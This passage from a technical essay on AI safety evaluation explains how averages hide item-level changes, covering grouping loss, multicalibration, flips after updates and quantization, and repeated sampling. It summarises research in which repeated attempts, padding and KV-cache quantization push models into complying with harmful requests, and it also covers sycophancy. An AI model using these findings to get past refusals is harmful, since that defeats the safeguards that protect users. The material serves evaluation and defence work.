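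In the bin where every forecast is 0.1, the grouping loss is 0.01. When the aggregate rate is used as the forecast for every item, the grouping loss equals the whole variance of $p_i$.

Kull and Flach illustrate grouping loss with eight items that a classifier has to label as positive or negative. The classifier gives four items a 0.9 chance of being positive, but two of these are certain to be positive and two have an even chance, so the correct average is 0.75. It gives the other four a 0.3 chance, although each has an even chance. Recalibration would change 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.3 to 0.5, which reduces the calibration term from about 0.031 to zero. It would not reduce the grouping loss, which is also about 0.031, because the certain items would still share a forecast of 0.75 with two even-chance items. Perfect calibration would therefore remove exactly half of the avoidable error. *Calibrating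 sufficiently* (2021) likewise argues that people who calibrate classifiers must not neglect grouping loss.

The formula can't be computed directly because $p_i$ is unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead divide items with the same forecast by some other feature and compare the observed frequencies. In their illustration, a classifier gives a group of cases a probability of 0.7, which is right on average. Splitting the group in half gives frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, so the grouping loss there is at least 0.01.

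This is only a minimum, because the cases within each half may differ too. Finer divisions can uncover more of the loss, but they also pick up more chance variation, which inflates the estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for this bias and for a second one caused by binning. If all forecasts between 0.5 and 1 go into one bin, the true probabilities in that bin will vary a lot even if every forecast is perfect. Binning therefore tends to make calibration look better than it is and grouping loss look worse. They still found grouping loss in existing image and language classifiers after these corrections, notably on data that differed from the training data.

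### Calibration for many groups at once

Another approach is to demand calibration within groups as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor multicalibrated if it is calibrated, to within a tolerance $\alpha$, on every group in a chosen collection. For every group $S$ and every forecast value $v$, the items in $S$ with that forecast must satisfy

$$|v - \text{mean of } p_i| \le \alpha$$

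(The full definition exempts a small share of the items in each group.)

There can be many groups, and they may overlap. They might include prompts in French, prompts about medicines, prompts that involve role-play, and all combinations of these. With a tolerance of 5 points, forecasting 10% for every item would fail this test in all four families of the earlier example.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor can be adjusted to satisfy multicalibration without increasing its squared error relative to the true probabilities. That's a considerable advantage over reporting a few categories chosen by hand.

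But the groups must be reasonably large and identifiable from the data available in advance. Protecting every conceivable group would require practically perfect predictions, which no small sample can support. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks at the outcomes and then finds a group of people who did better than predicted. The predictor may have overlooked something about these people, or they may just have been lucky. The problem is most extreme when an evaluator treats all the failed trials as a group, because even a correct 10% forecast of failure will always look 90 points too low on those trials.

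Errors can still cancel within each group. If half the French prompts never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time, a forecast of 10% for every French prompt is calibrated for the group. Detecting the problem requires the collection of groups to include one that separates the two halves.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have applied these tools to language models mainly to study confidence in factual answers, where the forecast is the probability that an answer is correct. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. They measured confidence by asking each question several times and checking whether the answers agreed.

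Overall, the model looked well calibrated, with its confidence close to its share of correct answers. When Chen and colleagues divided the people by nationality, calibration was still satisfactory for Americans and the French, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Their calibration errors may be missing from the overall curve because they cancelled out, but dilution alone could explain it if the badly calibrated groups were small.

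The summary scores for birth dates were not alarming. The Brier score was 0.114, of which calibration contributed 0.013 and grouping loss at least 0.002. The grouping loss may look small partly because 0.002 is only a lower bound. But grouping loss is also an average over all items, so large errors on a small group can barely raise it, just as they can barely raise a failure rate. Grouping loss is better than expected calibration error for finding hidden differences, but it doesn't replace looking at the groups.

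Chen and colleagues then used a decision tree to find subgroups in the model's internal representation of the questions, and calibrated each subgroup separately. This improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the stricter requirement of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues to the same kind of confidence scores.

Calibration can also vary by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA 3 was well calibrated only in English, so a pooled test with mostly English questions could hide its poor calibration in other languages. The paper also found that Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Pooling languages would not cancel Aya's errors, because they all have the same sign.

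None of this work measured unsafe behaviour. The same mathematics applies if the forecast is the probability of an unsafe response, but the size of the grouping loss in that case is unknown.

### Keeping forecasts and outcomes together

All the statistics so far, apart from those that need $p_i$ or a division into groups, summarise one table, which records how often each forecast was followed by each outcome. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, proposed basing verification on this table, the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. It can be read in two directions:

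$$p(f,x) = p(x\mid f)\,p(f) = p(f\mid x)\,p(x)$$

An evaluator can check calibration by taking the items with a predicted risk of 10% and measuring how often they fail. The evaluator can also take the responses that failed and look up the risk the developer had predicted for them. This second check is at least as important for safety, because it shows how many failures the developer had not expected.

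Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, show what the full distribution can add. They studied 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City. One automated system's forecasts were 0.62 °F too cold on average. Of its errors of up to 5 °F, 64% were on the cold side, but 11 of its 14 errors larger than 10 °F were on the warm side. Adding 0.62 °F to every forecast would have removed the average bias but made most of the largest errors slightly larger.

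The main drawback is the amount of data required. To compare two forecasting systems at Oklahoma City, whole degree by whole degree, Brooks and Doswell would have had to estimate 389,016 numbers from 590 days of data. They reduced this to 120 by using 5 °F bins and examining one system at a time. Pass-or-fail outcomes require far fewer estimates. With eleven possible forecasts, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, the table has only 21 free numbers.

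The table doesn't help with a plain safety score, though, because the forecast is always 10% and the table has only two entries, 10% failures and 90% passes. To learn more, the evaluator has to record which item each outcome came from.

### Can anyone know a single item's probability?

A serious objection to relying on $p_i$ is that individual probabilities usually can't be observed, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede. Perez-Lebel and colleagues say that estimating them is impossible in general. With one trial per item, no one can distinguish the three sets of items with a 10% aggregate rate from the outcomes alone. A meteorologist can't rerun last Tuesday to see how often it would have rained, so one could reasonably argue that forecasts should only have to be calibrated within sensible groups.

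This argument is good for weather and loans but much weaker for language models, because an evaluator can send the same prompt again with the model, settings and grader unchanged. Each item then has several labels, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues allow as an exception. Even two trials per item would distinguish the extreme cases. Both trials would fail on about 1% of items if every item fails one time in ten, but on 10% if a tenth of the items always fail and the rest never do.

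The reply works for test items because an evaluator can repeat them at will. Most conversations with real users happen once, in wording that nobody will use again. Like the meteorologist, a developer who wants to predict failures in these conversations has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count.

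## Stable averages over items that change

Because evaluators can send the same prompts again, they can compare two versions of a model prompt by prompt. A flip is an item whose result changes between two versions or two conditions. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 harmful prompts, updates it, and repeats the test:

| | Safe after | Unsafe after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe before | 840 | 60 | 900 |
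| Unsafe before | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Total after | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

The failure rate rises only from 10.0% to 10.2%, even though the result changes on 11.8% of the prompts. Responses to 60 prompts go from safe to unsafe, and responses to 58 go from unsafe to safe.

A reader who had only the two rates could not work this out, because they are consistent with anything from 2 flips to 202. The maximum is 202 because only 100 prompts were unsafe at first, so at most 100 could turn safe and offset new failures. If a failure rate stays the same, the share of items that flip can be at most twice that rate. For example, with a steady failure rate of 1%, at most 2% of the prompts can flip, so cancellation can't hide much in a test that a model nearly always passes.

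Statisticians usually compare paired pass-or-fail results with McNemar's test, which uses only the items that flipped. If the update had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 58 would occur 93% of the time (p = 0.93), so the test detects no overall effect. If the same 118 flips had split 80 to 38, p would be about 0.0002.

McNemar's test is the right test for a net change, but it doesn't measure how many items changed. If only two prompts had flipped, both to unsafe, the rate would have risen by the same 0.2 points and p would have been 0.5, lower than the p-value for the actual 118 flips.

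### Flips after updates and compression

Researchers first studied this problem in image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, used the term "negative flip" for an image that an old classifier got right and its replacement gets wrong. They argued that avoiding negative flips can matter as much in practice as lowering the overall error. They trained new classifiers with extra weight on the images that the old one had classified correctly.

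Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that improved the score only slightly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates of small open models. It divides the number of negative flips by the number of items the old model got right, which in the table above would be 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. On a set of 164 programming tasks, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu then tried to predict which items would break, using the models' confidence and various measures of how much the two versions differed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but no signal was best for every task or every update.

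Compression is a clearer case because it is meant to make a model cheaper to run without changing its behaviour. The usual method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right.

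The near-balance between answers that become wrong and answers that become right is odd, because on a question with four options a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its top option and the runner-up. Small disturbances mostly change answers with a narrow margin, and wrong answers tend to have narrower margins. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. If such a model started with 60% accuracy and half of the changed wrong answers became right, 3.0% of all answers would go from right to wrong and 2.6% from wrong to right. The difference in margins can explain this near-balance but does not guarantee it.

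In a much larger test, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave 31,275 questions to Clef, a model that chooses from fixed lists of options, and to compressed copies of it. One 4-bit copy got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong, so the changes nearly cancelled out, with a net loss of six. In another 4-bit format, 762 answers became wrong and 560 became right, and accuracy fell by 0.65 percentage points.

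Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual preferences change in reward models, which developers use to score a model's responses during training. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that one compressed reward model reversed 2.68% of its preferences while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

### Flips that happen by chance

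These differences could arise even if the model had not changed. An item with failure probability $p$ gives different results in two independent trials with probability $2p(1-p)$. If every item fails one time in ten, on average 18% of the items will flip between two runs of the same model. The 11.8% in the opening example could easily be due to chance.

This objection is correct about flip counts from single responses. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared small chat models with their compressed copies on 562 harmful requests, in a test that made refusing harder than usual. With randomness off, 104 requests flipped between Llama 3.2 3B and its 4-bit copy, exactly 52 in each direction. This looks like a textbook case of hidden cancellation. But with randomness on, the original and the copy disagreed on 19.4% of requests, and two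 runs of the original disagreed on 18.9%. (*The Instability of Safety* similarly found that refusals flipped across random seeds with the model unchanged.)

Turning randomness off doesn't fully answer the objection, because a tiny numerical difference can still change a close decision. Kaya's 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the safety labels flipped in the three models tested. None of the models showed a clear net change.

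Evaluators therefore need a noise floor, the number of flips that occur when nothing of interest has changed. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured one by restarting the server, changing the batch size and switching to different software for running the model. On a subset of 2,400 questions, these changes altered between 0 and 0.92% of the answers, while 4-bit compression altered 3.5% to 5.8%, so most of the flips under 4-bit compression are real effects of the compression. The mildest 8-bit format altered about 1%, barely more than the largest source of noise did.

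There is also an exact way to separate real changes from chance. Let $p_i$ be an item's failure probability before the change and $q_i$ its probability after. With one trial under each condition, the item flips with probability $p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i)$. Repeat runs flip with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$ before the change and $2q_i(1-q_i)$ after it. Subtracting the average of these two leaves

$$p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i) - \big[p_i(1-p_i) + q_i(1-q_i)\big] = (p_i-q_i)^2$$

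So the excess of flips between conditions over flips within them equals the mean squared change in failure probability, apart from sampling error.

Squaring makes this excess very small. The earlier update moved two items from a 10% failure probability to 0% and two from 10% to 20%. Comparing one trial before the update with one trial after gives flips on 18% of the items on average, the same as two runs of the old model would give. Two runs of the new model would differ on 16%. The excess is 18% minus the average of 18% and 16%, or one percentage point, even though every item's failure probability changed by ten points.

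Kaya's comparison of Llama with its 4-bit copy is therefore weak evidence about whether individual requests changed. The excess was close to zero, so there is no evidence that they did. But the uncertainty allows an excess of 3 or 4 points, which would correspond to a typical change of 17 to 20 points per request. An evaluator needs many trials on each item to get a more precise estimate.

### Irrelevant text before a question

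In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed meaningless text before ordinary benchmark questions and measured how each question's chance of a correct answer changed. They made ten versions of the text, each containing about 21,000 characters of random strings three to eight letters long. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four sets: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, twice for each version. The models used no step-by-step reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

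Let $s_{i0}$ be the chance of a correct answer to question $i$ without the text, and $s_{ij}$ the chance with version $j$. The change for that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

The average of $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two metrics. Instability is the mean absolute error again, with these changes in place of forecast errors, and worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the tenth of questions that suffered most:

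$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |\Delta_i| \qquad \text{worst-tail degradation} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst } m} \Delta_i, \quad m = \lceil n/10 \rceil$$

These are some of the results, in percentage points, after a correction for chance:

| Model and test | Accuracy without text | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
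| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |

On MMLU-Pro, gpt-4.1's average accuracy didn't change because gains on some questions fully offset losses on others, including an average loss of about 20 points on the 50 worst-affected questions. For gpt-5.4, losses outweighed gains by more than two to one, so its average fell, but by far less than the 26 points lost on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Most of DeepSeek's changes on SimpleQA were in the same direction, so they show up in its average.

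Mistral's result on GPQA is the most extreme. Its overall accuracy fell by 3 points, but its accuracy on 19 of the 190 questions fell by an average of 53 points. Gains on other questions offset more than half of the total loss.

### What survives the correction for noise

Chance inflates both metrics. Each question gets only twenty trials with the text and twenty without, so a question that a model gets right half the time would appear to change by about 13 points on average even if the text had no effect. Instability ignores direction, so it counts all of these chance differences as changes. Chance inflates the worst tenth even more, because that metric selects the questions with the unluckiest results.

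Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise with a bootstrap, which resamples the data already collected. For each question, they randomly draw two sets of responses from the 20 given without the text and treat one set as if it had been given with the text, so any difference between the sets is due to chance. They repeat this 1,000 times, calculate both metrics each time, and subtract the averages from the measured values. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, instability falls from 6.7 to 4.6 and worst-tail degradation from 36.8 to 26.2. When the measured effect is smaller, most of it is noise. For gpt-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, for example, worst-tail degradation falls from 16.9 to 4.3.

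The correction probably subtracts too much. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b has a corrected instability of 1.2 points and a mean change of −2.1. This is impossible for the true values, because the mean absolute change can't be smaller than the size of the mean change. Noise can add its full size to the measured change only where the true change is zero. On a question that really lost 50 points, noise can make the measured loss larger or smaller, and these errors largely cancel on average. Subtracting the full noise floor therefore tends to understate instability, provided that the responses are about as noisy with the text as without it.

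Zhang and colleagues also ran a second check that avoids the subtraction. They split the trials in half, used one half to choose the worst tenth of questions, and measured the drop on those questions in the other half. Bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second. The drop was 29.0 points for gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, with a 95% interval from 19.9 to 38.1, and 61.7 points for Mistral on GPQA. The estimate was higher than the bootstrap figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test, and all 32 intervals were above zero.

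The effect also appears without sampling noise. For some smaller models, Zhang and colleagues read the probability of the correct option directly from the model instead of sampling answers. On MMLU, an older exam benchmark, adding text lowered the average for the chat version of Gemma 4 12B by only 0.1 points, but the model's instability was 8.4 and its worst tenth of items lost 40.7 points.

Different models changed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise weakens such correlations, but Zhang and colleagues compared each model's changes in one half of its trials with those in the other half, and estimate from this that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. An evaluator therefore can't use one list of fragile questions for every model. Ambiguous wording didn't predict which questions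 would change either. Questions on which gpt-5.4 was already uncertain changed somewhat more, but uncertainty didn't predict whether the model would do better or worse on them.

Reasoning reduces instability, but only up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because working through a question doesn't supply a fact the model fails to recall. A little reasoning also made gpt-5.4 much more stable, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce its worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, its calculation errors mostly disappeared, but it still sometimes misread a question or applied the wrong rule.

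### The same test on harmful prompts

All of these tests measure ability. Zhang and colleagues removed questions on topics such as biosafety and cybersecurity in case they triggered the providers' abuse filters, so their results don't show whether irrelevant text makes refusals unstable.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, came close to testing this. They added up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of padding to harmful tasks for AI agents. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but to half its original level according to the results section. They report only overall refusal rates for each model, so readers can't tell whether any tasks changed against the trend. They also suspect that something other than safety training may have triggered some refusals, because some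 models' refusal rates rose sharply after a certain amount of padding.

No published study seems to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' full design with harmful prompts. The nearest evidence is the earlier experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which more randomness changed the results on individual harmful prompts in both directions but barely changed the average. That experiment used two Llama 2 models, which are now very old.

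Refusals may not behave like exam answers. The changes could all be in one direction, and the average would then reveal them on a test with only harmful prompts. In another of Kaya's tests, with 400 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit compression turned 54 of Llama 3.2 3B's responses from unsafe to safe and 13 from safe to unsafe, so its compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. The improved average still hides the 13 responses that became unsafe, though some of those changes may be due to chance.

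Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found much larger losses when they compressed the memory in which a model stores the conversation so far. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused before compression, and Qwen 2.5 7B with 90.3%. This metric leaves out requests that changed from compliance to refusal, so it can't show how far those changes offset the losses. But in one setup Qwen's refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero, a drop that is visible in the average.

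The other reason is that a shift in one direction can cancel out if it corrects the answers to some items and spoils the answers to others. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added unrelated passages to yes-or-no questions about images. On one benchmark, the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5 rose by 0.1 points while 9.0% of its answers flipped. The share of yes answers fell by 7.9 points, so about 94% of the flips were from yes to no. Roughly half of the flips corrected a mistake and half introduced one. Similarly, a model that became more cautious about everything could keep the same accuracy on a test with both harmful and harmless requests.

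### Cancellation across models

Averages over several models can hide changes, just as averages over items can. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a write-up of a pre-registered study, compares six models under four configurations. Scaffolding is software that splits up a task, calls a model several times and combines the results. One test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

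Each of the three scaffolds raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers across all six models by 2.1 to 2.5 points. But under a scaffold called map-reduce, which divides a task into pieces and merges the answers, Claude Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. These changes nearly canceled out, adding only a third of a point to the six-model average.

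Such large and opposite changes are very unlikely to be chance, but they may not be changes in sycophancy. The map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the models were often answering a different kind of question. A version that kept the options recovered 40% to 89% of the safety lost under map-reduce across the study's benchmarks. The researcher built the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and acknowledges that this could have favoured that model, but the main conclusions hold without it.

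An evaluator can easily avoid this form of cancellation by listing each model's score. But the scores for Opus and Llama are themselves averages over questions, and the published figures don't show how many questions changed in each direction.

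## Repeated sampling of the same prompt

Suppose two models each give an unsafe response 1% of the time on a test of 1,000 harmful prompts. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. The second always fails on ten of the prompts and never fails on the other 990. With one response per prompt, either model would fail about ten times. With 100 responses per prompt, the first model would fail at least once on about 63% of the prompts, and the second on only 1%.

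Each model would still fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 responses, an aggregate rate of about 1%. The evenly risky model's failures would be spread over about 634 prompts, while the all-or-nothing model would fail 100 times on each of its ten failing prompts.

### Average, any-failure and all-safe rates

If a prompt fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, all $k$ trials pass with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one fails with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 0.634. Averaging over $n$ items gives three different scores:

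$$\text{average rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i \qquad \text{any-failure rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \qquad \text{all-safe rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-p_i)^k$$

The any-failure and all-safe rates add up to 1. With one trial per item, the any-failure rate equals the average failure rate. With more trials it rises, unless every item always passes or always fails, so readers can't interpret it unless the evaluator also states $k$, the number of trials per item.

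| Trials per prompt | Average rate, both models | Any-failure rate, evenly risky | Any-failure rate, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 1% |
| 500 | 1% | 99.3% | 1% |

These two models are the extreme cases for an average rate of 1%. To see why, write $g(p) = 1-(1-p)^k$. Its second derivative is $-k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}$, which is never positive, so $g$ is concave: each further increase in $p$ adds less to the chance of at least one failure. Take two prompts that each fail 1% of the time. After 100 trials, each has a 63.4% chance of having failed. If their probabilities were 0% and 2% instead, the chances would be 0% and 86.7%, which average only 43.4%. The same holds for any number of prompts (this is Jensen's inequality), so for a given average, the any-failure rate is highest when all prompts have the same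 failure probability. It is lowest when every prompt either always fails or never does, because $g(p)$ is at least $p$. Together,

$$\bar p \;\le\; \text{any-failure rate} \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

Two models with the same average safety score can pose different risks when users can repeat a prompt. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of responding unsafely to each of 1,000 prompts, while another always responds unsafely to ten of them and never to the rest. If each user asks once, both average one unsafe response per hundred requests. A user who keeps asking will eventually get an unsafe response to any of the 1,000 prompts from the first model, but to only ten from the second. The second model can still do serious harm if one of those ten asks how to make a weapon.

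### Failures that five responses miss

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark organised by risks named in regulations and policies. They collected five responses to each prompt and then, in a separate run, 150. This table compares their counts with the two extremes, calculated from the average rates:

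| | Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 responses | Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 responses | Gemma 3n E4B, 5 responses | Gemma 3n E4B, 150 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |
| Expected if all-or-nothing | about 430 | about 430 | about 36 | about 36 |
| Expected if evenly risky | about 1,840 | practically all 5,694 | about 180 | about 3,490 |

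Both models are somewhere between the extremes. Their failures are heavily concentrated, since almost three quarters of the prompts never drew an unsafe response from Qwen in 150 tries. But hundreds of other prompts drew unsafe responses only occasionally, and most of these drew none in five trials. Qwen passed all five trials on 4,923 prompts but failed at least once on 790 of them (16.0%) in the longer run. Gemma passed all five on 5,610 and failed at least once on 214 of them (3.8%).

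The average stayed steady because it was already accurate in the short run, when it used all 28,470 responses, while the verdict on each prompt used only five. The models did not change between the runs, so cancellation does not explain the steady average.

Some of these failures may be mistakes by the grader. It agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 responses, and every extra response is another chance for a false alarm. But mistakes spread evenly over all responses can't explain much. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have flagged about 14% of prompts at least once in 150 responses, and Gemma failed even once on only 5% of prompts. The grader may still have repeatedly misjudged responses to particular prompts.

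Sending every prompt 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which ones were worth repeating. They trained a standard machine-learning model (boosted decision trees) to predict failures in the five-response run from a numerical representation of each prompt's meaning and 35 simple text features, such as length and readability. They then ranked the prompts that had passed all five trials by predicted risk, scoring each prompt with a model trained only on prompts with other intents.

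For Qwen, the top tenth of this ranking contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4%, compared with about 10% for a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed is much simpler and did nearly as well, with 24.0% for Qwen and 16.8% for Gemma. Failures apparently cluster by subject or phrasing, so one failure is a good reason to test similar prompts more thoroughly.

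Repeatedly sampling only the tenth of prompts with the highest predicted risk takes about 74,000 extra responses for Qwen instead of 738,000. But three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside that tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore warn that a low predicted risk doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks its words, and a seed is the number that starts the random choices. *The Instability of Safety* tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at four temperatures and with five seeds. Each model gave 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts, and a grader labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

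Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Many of these label changes were between refusal and partial help. When partial help counted as refusal, the average share of prompts with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Labels were especially unstable for requests for copyrighted text, perhaps because it is less clear whether a model should refuse them.

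Flips became more common as the temperature rose. Across five seeds, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was at its lowest, 3.0%, at temperature 1. An evaluator who looked only at full compliance would have picked the least stable setting as the safest. (It may not be safer at all, since very random responses are sometimes too incoherent to count as help.)

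For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response had the same label as the majority of 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts. *The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three responses per prompt, which raises agreement to about 95%. Three responses are a reasonable number for finding a model's usual behaviour, but the majority is a poor standard for safety. If a model fully complies with a prompt nine times in 20 and refuses the other 11 times, the prompt still counts as a refusal. A model that fails on a prompt 5% of the time will pass three trials in a row 86% of the time.

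The paper also estimates how many attempts an attacker would need. Among the 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one fully compliant response, the median expected number of attempts was two. This figure understates the attempts needed for most prompts because it excludes every combination that never produced full compliance in 20 tries. A combination that succeeds less than once in 30 attempts would usually be excluded.

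Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed stress testing from electronics, where engineers run components under harsh conditions to expose faults sooner. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered 90 AIRBench prompts three times each at temperature 0, then up to 100 times each at several temperatures. For every model, the share of prompts without any failure was lower in the second test. This had to happen if any prompts fail occasionally, because a prompt that fails with probability $p$ has a $(1-p)^k$ chance of getting through $k$ runs without a failure, and that chance shrinks as $k$ grows. The drop alone is therefore not much of a finding.

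The comparison between models depends heavily on what counts as a failure. At temperature 0, Gemma 3n E4B gave harmful responses 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 1.3%, a ratio of about four. The ratio rises to 11 if inadequate refusals also count as failures. It falls to 2.5 if gibberish counts as well, because GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish about 6% of the time and Gemma almost never did.

### Attacks that only ask again

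Attack success rates are usually any-failure rates, because they count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition alone raises these rates by sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model. With one response per request, none of their three graders counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the grader.

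The 100% came from a grader that only checks for phrases typical of refusals, so it counts incoherent text as a success. The 50% came from a language model that judged whether each answer was specific and convincing. One of the researchers also read the responses and informally estimated about 42%.

A model can refuse well over nine times in ten and still comply at least once with half the requests when each is tried 100 times. By the inequality above, Llama 2's any-failure rate of 50% after 100 tries requires an average failure rate of at least 0.7%. The lack of any successful attack in the 50 single responses suggests that the average was below about 6%.

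Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number and arrangement of attempts for two attack methods against another model. One method had the higher success rate before the change, 64% to 32%, and the lower one after it, 16% to 66%. They recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts instead of reporting it for a single number, and testing the undisguised requests with as many attempts as the attack gets. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of an attack's success comes from asking many times.

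### Consistency in tests of ability

Repeated tries usually raise a model's score on tests of ability, because many benchmarks give credit if any one of several answers is right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure consistency instead. Their 544 prompts are easy for people and come in families of four closely related prompts. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

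The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success per family of related prompts was enough, but they averaged 85.8% when the score required consistent success across repeated tries and related prompts. The gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent model to 80.1 points for the least consistent.

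Much of the drop for the best models is expected, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 88.5% of the time. The strict score is still worth reporting because someone who relies on a model for a series of simple tasks needs all of them done correctly. It corresponds to the all-safe rate, which counts only the prompts that a model handles safely every time.

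### What a few trials can establish

Suppose an item passes all of its $k$ trials. The highest failure probability consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

If all five responses to a prompt are safe, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 45%. The bound falls to 3.0% for 100 safe responses and 2.0% for 150, and is roughly $3/k$ for large $k$, where $k$ is the number of trials. Five safe responses are therefore very weak evidence about a prompt considered alone.

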